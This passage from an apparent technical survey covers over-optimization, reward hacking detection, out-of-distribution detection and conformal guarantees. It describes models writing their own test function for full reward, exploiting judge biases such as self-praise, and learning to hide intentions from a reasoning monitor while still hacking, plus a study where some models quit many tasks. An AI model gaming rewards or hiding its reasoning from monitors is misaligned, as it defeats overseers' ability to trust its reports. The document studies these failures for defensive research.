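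*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) keeps the test but adds twice the measurement error to the measured gain. If the error and the predicted gain are both one percentage point, a step that appears to lose a point still gets a ratio of 1. This allowance stops noise from halting progress, but it also lets the optimizer accept steps that make things slightly worse. The paper deals with decisions that change the data they apply to, so measuring a step's gain requires a trial deployment. Language models have the same problem, because measuring a new policy's gain requires generating responses from it.

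### When the true reward is expensive

If gain is measured in proxy reward, the ratio of measured to predicted gain tests only the optimizer's local approximation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the true reward fell, so a ratio test on the proxy could have passed at every step.

A developer therefore needs a substitute for the true gain. People can judge a small sample of the new policy's responses, or a larger reward model can score them, though it may share some of the proxy's errors. Indirect methods estimate whether the old data can still support conclusions about the new policy, or look for signs that usually accompany over-optimization. A developer could also use a scaling law like Aouad and colleagues' to fix a KL budget in advance, but it wouldn't account for what happens during the run.

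### How much do the old data still count?

Suppose a developer has true-reward labels for n responses from the reference policy and wants to estimate the new policy's average reward. Each label gets a weight w, the factor by which the new policy has raised or lowered that response's probability. If a few weights are very large, the estimate depends on only a few labels. The effective sample size,

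n/(1 + χ²),

is roughly the number of responses from the new policy itself that would give the same precision. *Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) motivates the formula with a bound on the mean squared error that is proportional to (1 + χ²)/n.

At a chi-squared divergence of 99, 10,000 reference responses have an effective sample size of 100. If rewards are 0 or 1, the standard error of the estimated average can then be about 5 percentage points instead of 0.5. *Importance Sampling* (2015) notes that the number of samples needed grows linearly with chi-squared divergence and exponentially with KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, 10,000 reference responses have an effective sample size of less than one.

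In practice, programs estimate the effective sample size from the weights, as (Σw)²/Σw². This estimate can be far too high if the sample misses a rare response. Suppose fine-tuning raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in two and halves the probability of everything else. Chi-squared is about 250,000, so 10,000 reference responses have an effective sample size of 0.04. But 99% of samples of that size don't contain the rare response. Every weight in them is 0.5, so the formula returns 10,000, the maximum. Checking the average weight would expose the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5.

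Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, find so many assumptions and approximations in the derivation of the effective sample size formula that they hesitate to call it even a reasonable approximation. The formula is best used as a warning, because a low value is a good reason to collect new data but a high value is only weak evidence that the existing data are adequate.

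For language models, the effective sample size depends heavily on whether the weights apply to tokens or to whole responses. A response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences per token can leave a few responses dominating an update, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains. If the effective sample size is 99% of the actual number for single tokens in every context, it is about 0.004% for 1,000-token responses.

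*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) uses the per-token version to limit each update. The effective share of the batch, a number between 0 and 1, caps the weight of every token. As the share falls, the penalty for moving away from the sampling policy grows. The paper tests this method on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a low-precision copy generating the responses. By the 30th iteration, ordinary GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five mathematics benchmarks, while the paper's method stayed above it.

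*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) uses the effective sample size as an alarm. The researchers trained two small Qwen models on arithmetic puzzles, using responses generated by an outdated copy of each model. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, reweighting the responses to correct for the difference between model and copy stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the actual sample size. Updating the copy whenever this happened prevented collapses that KL divergence, measured on the copy's own text, did not detect. The runs lasted only 40 steps, and the method didn't make up for outdated data. On the smaller model it reached 31.7% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for training on fresh responses.

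An effective sample size describes the data and not the reward. It can be close to perfect while the reward model is badly wrong.

### How much search can a learned score support?

Bakshi and Bose looked for a way to test the score itself. At each moment, their robot planner takes a plan from a cloned policy, which imitates demonstrations, and generates 256 variations of it. A learned scorer rates the variations, and the robot carries out the first action of their weighted average. With equal weights there is no search, and the planner searches harder as more of the weight goes to the top-scoring plans.

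Let σ_J be the spread (standard deviation) of the scores across the 256 plans, σ_e the spread of the scorer's errors, and s the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the chosen weights and equal weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving a distance s raises the average score by at most σ_J·s. By the change-of-measure bound from the first section, the average error can rise by as much as σ_e·s. The guaranteed true gain is therefore at most

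(σ_J − σ_e)·s.

If the errors vary as much as the scores do, no choice of weights gives a certifiable gain. If they vary less, some search is certifiably safe, and the best weights come from a chi-squared penalty, which makes a plan's weight rise linearly with its score above a cutoff. The planner should lower the penalty's strength, λ, until λ·s falls to σ_e. It can calculate s from its own weights, so only σ_e is unknown.

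This analysis gives only a weak guarantee for hard search. Putting all the weight on one of 256 plans gives an s of about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the best score is on average at most 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the guarantee typically turns negative once σ_e exceeds about a fifth of σ_J. Generating more plans lowers that threshold, because s grows with the square root of the number of plans and the top score grows much more slowly.

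The condition is easier to check as a correlation. With the true return expressed in the scorer's units, the error spread σ_e equals σ_J·√(1 − ρ²), where σ_J is the score spread and ρ is the correlation between score and true return across the planner's proposals. A gain can be certified only if ρ is positive. If ρ is 0.07, the error spread is 99.8% of the score spread, and almost no gain can be certified.

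### What harder search did

Bakshi and Bose tested simulated walking robots, with preference labels from crowd workers, and a robot arm, with labels that were either synthetic or their own. In the main tests, the planner used the exact simulator to predict the results of its plans, so a perfect scorer provides a fair comparison. The table shows average true return.

| Method | Cheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
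|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Cautious ensemble, hard search | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
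| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

With human labels, hard search left the drawer shut in all 20 runs, and its return was 76% below the cloned policy's. The labels matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the person made a choice, so the problem seems to be the 55 pairs the person couldn't tell apart. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when all 300 pairs were in their true order, but never when only the decided pairs were. The planner chooses among variations of a single plan, so it depends on getting close comparisons right.

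Held-out accuracy gave no warning either. The scorer trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels had 88% held-out accuracy, but its correlation with true return on the planner's own proposals was only 0.07. The hopper's scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 per step on the labelled data but reached 0.66 on the proposals. In 11 of 13 settings, the correlation on the proposals predicted to within 6% how fast the true return would change as search began.

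A ratio test using only the learned score would have caught some of these failures. On the plate task and with human labels, harder search lowered the learned score of the robot's actual behavior, which suggests that promising plans were failing when carried out. With synthetic drawer labels, that score rose sharply as the true return fell, so the test would have missed the failure.

### Ensembles and calibration

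One way to estimate a scorer's error without true rewards is to train several scorers and measure how much they disagree. In these experiments, the disagreement among five scorers underestimated the spread of the error by a factor of up to 2.8, at which point it accounts for only 13% of the error's variance. Scorers trained on the same labels make many of the same mistakes, and measuring disagreement misses those.

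The cautious ensemble in the table subtracts one standard deviation of the scorers' scores from their average. It opened the drawer in all 10 runs with synthetic labels but in only one of 10 with human labels, and it did slightly worse than a single scorer on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the method helps when the planner reaches unfamiliar states that the scorers overrate by different amounts. When the scorers all make the same mistake, only gentler search helps. They also cite research on language models in which ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

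Their own solution is to measure the error where the planner searches. Someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, and c is the share of pairs that the scorer ranks the same way. If scores and true returns are jointly normal, their correlation is sin(π(c − ½)), which is 0 when c is 50% and 0.71 when c is 75%. The program uses this correlation to estimate σ_e, then applies the stopping rule above. If the correlation is zero or negative, the program doesn't search.

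The rule prevents severe failures more reliably than it finds improvements. When the true return supplied the rankings, the drawer and plate tasks kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return, and every run succeeded. Hard search with the same five scorers succeeded in 8 of 10 runs on the drawer and 6 of 10 on the plate. With the human-label scorer, the rule correctly prevented search. But it also missed gains on the window task, where search helps, and in four of the table's five columns the cloned policy did better without a planner.

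An estimate from a hundred pairs is also rough. If the true correlation is 0.07, the expected agreement is 52%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A sample could therefore show 62% agreement, which the formula would convert to a correlation of 0.37.

A more serious weakness appears when people do the ranking. One author ranked 100 pairs of proposals to calibrate a scorer trained on the same author's labels, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, the planner barely searched and the robot opened the drawer every time. If a scorer has learned a person's mistakes, its scores can match that person's rankings even when both are wrong. Ties were also part of the problem, because both authors called about 70% of the pairs too close to judge, which left the easier ones. With a correction for this, the first author's calibration led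 to success in all 10 runs.

Better labels helped more than better stopping rules. When half of the 500 drawer labels went to the planner's own episodes, hard search scored 834 instead of 504, and the cautious ensemble scored 975, above the cloned policy. Dandapanthula and colleagues' envelope sampling applies the same principle to language models. The evidence for robots comes from simulations with small scorers, two human labellers and usually 10 runs per result.

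### Predicting when reward hacking will start

Reward hacking is over-optimization in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its code. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict the onset of reward hacking before training starts. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks.

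Their main experiments used coding problems with a known loophole. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but the model could earn full reward by writing that function itself. Their simulator, SimHack, sorts responses into correct ones, hacks and everything else. It starts with the rates at which the untrained model produces each kind on each problem. At every simulated step, it draws responses at the current rates, determines which ones the reward would reinforce, and adjusts the rates on all the problems. The sizes of these adjustments, including how much a hack on one problem encourages hacks on others, come from real training runs.

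The simulator, fitted to 10 runs of a 600-million-parameter model, predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training recipes, which differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and its rank correlation with the real onset was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five others gave an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

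The average error makes both methods look slightly better than they are. Both had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached the threshold, in which case the paper counts the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's error is 12.9%. SimHack was also barely better than five real runs at predicting how early the earliest fifth of runs would start hacking, which a cautious developer would most want to know.

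Its advantage is that each further simulation takes almost no compute once the 10 small runs are done. Those runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulations to screen different orderings of the same problems. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with the four orderings they picked than with four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first tended to make hacking start earlier, perhaps because it leaves the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, until the end. A model that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner.

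These tests give no false-alarm rate, because every environment contained a loophole. The simulator also needs the same pool of problems as the runs it is based on, and a program that recognizes hacks. The researchers could write such a program because they knew what the loophole was, but a developer worried about an undiscovered flaw doesn't have that knowledge.

### Finding the onset in training logs

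Language models increasingly act as judges in training, scoring open-ended responses against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking in this setting by adding a known bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 whenever the response had a particular feature, such as praising itself. The first judge's score served as the clean reward.

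A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained in eight settings learned to exploit the reward's bias in six of them. The onset was defined as the first step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between biased and clean reward, and the share of top-scoring responses with the favoured feature. Twelve combinations of thresholds gave a range of onset steps, and the most frequent one became the reference.

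The detector is a language-model agent that reads the log of prompts, responses and total scores but doesn't see the clean reward. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut the model may have learned, writes code to count it, and narrows down when it began to spread. The table compares this agent with a general coding agent (Claude Code running Claude Opus) and a simple monitor that judges three responses at each of 16 steps without comparing steps.

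| Bias and task | Reference onset (range) | Detection agent | Coding agent | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Format, instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Friendly tone, health | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
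| Self-praise, health | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |

The detection agent was off by 20 steps on average and cost about 5 cents per run. Four general coding agents also found hacking in every run, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps. Showing the simple monitor the scores didn't help, and it still missed three runs.

Some of the onset estimates were far too early. The coding agent reported format hacking 180 steps before the reference onset, and a version running Claude Haiku reported self-praise on the health task at step 158 instead of 460. In live training, these would have been false alarms. But every run in the comparison eventually contained hacking, so the results don't show how often a detector would falsely flag a run without it. The two settings where the model never exploited the bias could have provided some evidence, but the comparison leaves them out.

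The agent also had the complete log, so it could look for the shortcut where it was already widespread and easier to recognize, then trace it back. Noticing a shortcut as it spreads is a different task, and it is still unknown how soon the agent would raise an alarm during a run.

### Signals inside the network

A detector could also use the model's activations. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a layer's energy loss as the sum of the absolute values of its inputs minus the same sum for its outputs. The final layer's energy loss rose during reinforcement learning in all four models they tested, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The rise tended to be much larger for responses that GPT-4 classed as hacks, such as wordy or overcautious ones, than for normal responses. People agreed with GPT-4's classification more than 95% of the time.

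The signal requires very little extra computation, but its accuracy is unclear. The paper's main text shows the distributions of energy loss for normal and hacked responses, but it doesn't choose a threshold or report detection and false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rate matters most early on, when hacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of normal responses. If one response in a thousand is a hack, fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, it would take about 260,000 responses for the number of alarms to be two standard errors above the number expected without hacks.

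The theory behind energy loss is weaker than the measurements. Miao and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a response can depend on its prompt. The limit contains the average of (energy loss + α)², where α is the average size of the layer's output minus that of its input. Since −α is the average energy loss, the limit depends on how much energy loss varies between prompts, and a rise of the same size on every prompt wouldn't change it. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their argument covers only below-average energy losses and leaves the effect of larger ones open, but hacked responses have unusually large losses. A second theorem uses the size of the layer's output instead of the energy loss.

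The same paper also turns the signal into a penalty by subtracting a multiple of the change in energy loss from the reward. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 3 model to one trained with a KL penalty in 51% of comparisons, preferred the KL model in 20%, and rated the rest as ties. Against a model trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, the split was 45% to 23%. These are good results for a training method, but once training penalizes energy loss, a low value may mean only that the model has learned to keep it low.

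*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains linear classifiers on features extracted from a model's activations and scores each token as the model generates it. Signs of hacking often appeared in these scores before they were visible in the finished response. The pattern over time differed between models, and according to the paper, the classifiers may be less stable when the data change.

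### Detectors have valid regions too

Every detector here is calibrated on particular runs, models or proposals. Optimization can move a model away from these, just as it moves a policy away from a reward model's training data. Bakshi and Bose found that in every task where hard search exploited the scorer, except the cheetah, the scorer ranked plans less accurately in the states that hard search visited than in those the cloned policy visited. A calibration done before the search would therefore have been too optimistic. The overlap score for fine-tuning has a similar limit, since it gave useful warnings when all the weights changed but not under LoRA.

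Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a signal used to stop or penalize training comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward. In one experiment their survey describes, a monitor caught reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a model's written reasoning. When the monitor's verdict became part of the reward, models learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning and kept hacking.

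A developer can reduce both problems by keeping at least one check out of the training objective and repeating the calibration as the model changes, with labellers who did not produce the original data. At 100 pairs per check, a check every 50 steps would take 1,000 comparisons over a 500-step run, half as many as Bakshi and Bose used to train their largest scorers.

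## How can one tell in use that an input lies outside the range a guarantee covers?

Once a model is in use, its inputs can change even though its weights stay fixed. Detecting this takes two kinds of test. The first checks whether a single input is unlike the data behind the guarantee. It is needed to catch one strange request in a million, which hardly affects the statistics of the whole stream of inputs. The second checks whether the stream itself has changed. If medical questions rise from 5% to 20% of a chatbot's traffic, only this test can reveal the change, because each question may still look familiar.

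A program can compute a new certified radius for each input, but most assurances are based on a test set and don't cover inputs unlike those in it.

### Judging one input

Researchers call the first task out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest class probability is low. This can fail badly far from the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network, whose units replace negative numbers with zero, divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. An input that moves outward in a straight line eventually stays in one region. From there, each class's score changes at a constant rate, so the top class's lead grows without limit. With two classes and a lead that grows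 by 0.1 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% after 10 units, 99.3% after 50 and 99.995% after 100.

The theorem covers almost every direction, provided no two classes have identical slopes in the outer region. It doesn't apply directly to images because pixel values are bounded. As a remedy for overconfidence, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score dominates far from the data.

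Confidence also misleads when inputs are not unusually far from the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other, because it never had to learn what sets airplanes apart. Across 14 image models, confidence-based detectors set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other datasets.

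A second kind of detector measures distance in activation space. Let h be the activations in a late layer, μ_c their average for class c, and Σ their covariance matrix within classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

The inverse covariance in the squared Mahalanobis distance, D², converts distances into standard deviations. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a shift of 5 in the first adds 0.25 to D², while a shift of 1 in the second adds 100. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers.

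Mahalanobis distance can't detect a difference that the network has discarded. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, it distinguished dogs from those classes with an AUC of only 0.54, where guessing gives 0.50. In larger models, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUC by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best directions for one set of images worked worse on others.

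The third approach is to train a generative model, which assigns a likelihood to every input, and flag inputs with low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that likelihood alone can't show whether an input resembles the training data, because models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs give higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 itself. According to *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), simpler images tend to get higher likelihoods whatever they show.

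*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) explains that the most likely inputs need not be typical ones. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it occurs only about 3 times in 100,000. A typical sequence has about 10 tails. The paper therefore tests whether likelihoods look like those of the training data, and treats unusually high likelihoods as suspicious as well as unusually low ones.

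### Can any detector come with a guarantee?

Detectors usually learn from familiar data alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this is enough. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible for its class of detectors as the amount of familiar data grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. If the unfamiliar data are unrestricted, detection is not learnable for any class that contains at least two distinct detectors.

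The proof uses inputs that could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. When an input is equally probable under both, the best detector accepts it if 1% of traffic is unfamiliar and rejects it if 99% is. The familiar training data are the same in both cases, so they give the algorithm no basis for choosing between accepting and rejecting the input.

Even without such overlap, detectors built from fully connected neural networks can learn to identify out-of-range inputs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

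Fang and colleagues also prove positive results, including one for cases where there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and, for each, a single detector is close to optimal against all the unfamiliar data that might accompany it. This condition is more plausible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, turn several of the negative results into positive ones by using a weaker standard, non-uniform learnability, which doesn't require one rate of learning to hold for every case. Detection often works, but a developer has to assume something about the unfamiliar data before claiming a guarantee.

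### Language models and agents

*AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a language model trained to summarize news that receives a recipe. Many existing detectors for such inputs assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes. Text generators have no such list, so researchers have developed detectors that work on text directly.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three text encoders convert each prompt into vectors, and the detector checks whether the prompt's nearest neighbours are arranged as they would be for a harmless prompt. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that one version of the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful text. PolyGuard is a model trained to recognize harmful content.

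| Source of harmful text | False alarms, Ganguly and colleagues | False alarms, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| AdvBench | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| JailbreakBench | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| HarmBench | 58.5% | 64.5% |
| XSTest | 87.6% | 87.1% |

The 2% figure may make the detector look better than it is. OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the harmless prompts are instructions written for AI assistants, so the detector may partly be separating two kinds of text. On XSTest's harmful requests, which are short, plainly worded questions, the detector did little better than chance, because a dangerous request can look ordinary.

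False alarms matter too, since most unfamiliar inputs are harmless. On OR-Bench, which tests for refusals of harmless prompts that seem dangerous, the same version had a false-alarm rate of 25.2%, compared with 14.8% for Llama Guard, another trained safety model. If only one unfamiliar request in 1,000 were harmful, even a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would raise 999 false alarms for each harmful request it flagged.

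Access to the model's activations may help less than one would hope. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) found that adding hidden states to a combination of all the signals available from a model's output raised the AUC for spotting wrong answers by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Probes on activations can also fail when the format changes.

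Each step an agent takes may look normal even when the sequence is going wrong. *TrajAD* (2026) reports that general-purpose models struggled to tell faulty sequences of actions from normal ones, while a detector trained for this task did better and could locate the faulty step, so that the agent could return to it. The faulty examples were made by altering correct sequences, and an agent's natural mistakes may look different. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent can also cause its own distribution shift, because its actions change what it sees next.

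### Noticing a change in the stream

A two-sample test compares a reference sample with recent inputs. It measures how much they differ and raises an alarm if a difference that large would be rare between two samples from the same source. Ganguly and colleagues note that this is easier than deciding about each input separately.

Suppose a detector flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 95% of a new kind, and the new kind makes up 1% of traffic. The overall share of flagged inputs rises from 5% to 5.9%. Only 16% of the flagged inputs are of the new kind, so a single flag is weak evidence that an input is new. But a developer can detect the rise in the overall share 90% of the time, with a 1% chance of a false alarm, by comparing about 16,600 ordinary inputs with the same number from the mixed traffic.

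The required sample size depends heavily on the detector. If the detector flags only 20% of the new inputs, the overall flag rate rises to just 5.15%, and each sample must contain about 560,000 inputs. The required size grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference in flag rates. Even with the better detector, detecting a change that affects 0.1% of traffic takes about 1.5 million inputs per sample. A busy chatbot might receive that many in a day, but a hospital system might take years.

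False alarms add up when a test is repeated. A daily test with a 1% false-alarm rate will raise three or four a year even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests can limit the chance of raising even one false alarm over the whole period. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) cites tests of this kind based on conformal prediction, along with methods for finding when a change occurred.

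### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one, with a guaranteed probability that the set contains the correct answer. For a multiple-choice model and a target of 90%, the steps are as follows:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct answer.
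3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 0.80.
4. For a new question, keep every answer whose score is at most 0.80, which means a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives four answers probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, the set contains the first two. The guarantee requires the 99 questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90% of the time. In general, for a chosen error rate α and n calibration questions, the threshold is the score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and coverage is at least 1 − α. The argument assumes nothing about the model, so the guarantee holds even for a very bad one, though its sets will be large.

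Coverage is an average over all questions, so a 90% guarantee can hold even if the prediction sets miss the correct answer to every question on a topic that makes up 10% of the traffic.

The same ranking argument can set the threshold for any of the detectors above. Suppose the detector has scored 999 familiar inputs and flags a new input only if its anomaly score exceeds the 950th smallest of those scores. This limits the false alarm rate on familiar inputs to 5%, but does not guarantee that the detector catches any minimum share of unfamiliar inputs.

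### How the guarantee decays

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that if new questions come from a different distribution, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the old distribution and the new one. For a fixed threshold, coverage is the probability that the set contains the correct answer, and no event's probability can change by more than that distance. With a 90% target, coverage is at least 85% at a distance of 0.05 and at least 60% at 0.3, but a distance of 0.9 leaves no guarantee. If 1% of traffic is of a new kind, overall coverage is still at least 89%, even if the sets are wrong for every question of that kind.

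Barber and colleagues extend this to gradual drift by giving each calibration point a weight that the developer fixes in advance. For independent data, coverage falls by at most twice the weighted average distance between each calibration point's distribution and the new point's. Suppose this distance grows by 0.001 with each step into the past. With 1,000 equally weighted points, the bound on lost coverage is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. If each point instead gets 95% of the weight of the one after it, the bound is 3.8 points, and a method with a 90% target covers at least 86.2%. But if the weights shrink too quickly, too little data remains. At 89%, the method must include every possible answer to maintain the guarantee.

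Developers rarely know the total variation distance, and estimating it from samples is impractical for complex data. But coverage depends only on the scores, so comparing the score distributions is enough. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is often much smaller than the total variation distance. Calculating the scores still requires correct answers for recent inputs. A developer who has correct answers for 400 inputs can measure coverage directly, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points near 90%.

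The guarantee can fail even when the questions don't change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only a trained model's quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory) and temperature (how strongly the model favours its top answers). They tested eight models with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with one fixed configuration in use, coverage averaged 90.2% when they calibrated under that configuration, but 63.9% when they calibrated under others, with a low of 50.8%.

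In the example above, halving the temperature changes the probabilities from 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% to about 83%, 14%, 2% and 1%. With the old threshold, the second answer drops out of the set, so the set is wrong if that answer was correct. A detector that examines only the questions would miss this. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating separately for each configuration and using the most permissive threshold, which preserves coverage for all of them but makes the sets larger. The effect of a mismatch varied between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage instead of lowering it.

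Free-form text is harder because nobody can list every possible answer. Doula and Mühlhäuser cite methods that produce a set of candidate responses or filter out doubtful claims. Filtering can offer, for instance, a 90% chance that all the claims left in a response are correct. Both kinds of method guarantee only the property labelled in the calibration data, so a guarantee about factual errors doesn't cover harmful advice.

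### What to do after an alarm

A system that detects an unfamiliar input can abstain, ask a person or hand the task to a simpler system. Abstaining suits a chatbot better than a car on a motorway, where doing nothing is dangerous. A simpler system helps only if it is reliable on the input that caused the alarm. Asking a person takes time and labour. At a million requests a day, a 5% false-alarm rate sends 50,000 harmless requests to reviewers. If each takes two minutes to review, that is a day's work for more than 200 people.

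*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that distribution shift is inevitable and that developers should train agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. The paper tests part of this idea in CoinRun, a video game where an agent must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere. The agent could ask for help from a second agent trained on those levels. It asked either when it was unsure which action to take or when an anomaly detector flagged what it saw.

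Asking for help improved the results, but the timing was poor. Agents that relied on their uncertainty over actions mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as the anomaly detector. The agent's internal representation apparently didn't include the coin, since the agent had never needed it to earn reward. A helper trained on raw images from the test levels did ask when the coin appeared, so better timing was possible, but a developer wouldn't normally have such training data.

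The experiment added requests for help to an already trained agent instead of training the agent to be cautious. The pessimistic imitator described earlier builds caution into learning and is supported by a proof, but it needs an infeasible amount of computation.

Instructions are a simpler way to encourage caution. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and door locks. The users' requests were innocent but left out important details. Telling the models to quit if they couldn't rule out harm, or needed more information, raised average safety by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Just mentioning that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. Qwen3-32B, one of the models tested, scored all the results, including its own.

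The average loss in helpfulness was small, but the results differed between models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, with GPT-4o's helpfulness falling from 1.16 to 0.85. The open-weight models changed less on safety and became slightly more helpful. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, GPT-5 quit 12%, and Llama 3.1 8B never quit. The simulator made every task risky on purpose, so a high rate of quitting was often appropriate. A developer would have to run the same instruction on ordinary work to learn how many harmless jobs it would interrupt.
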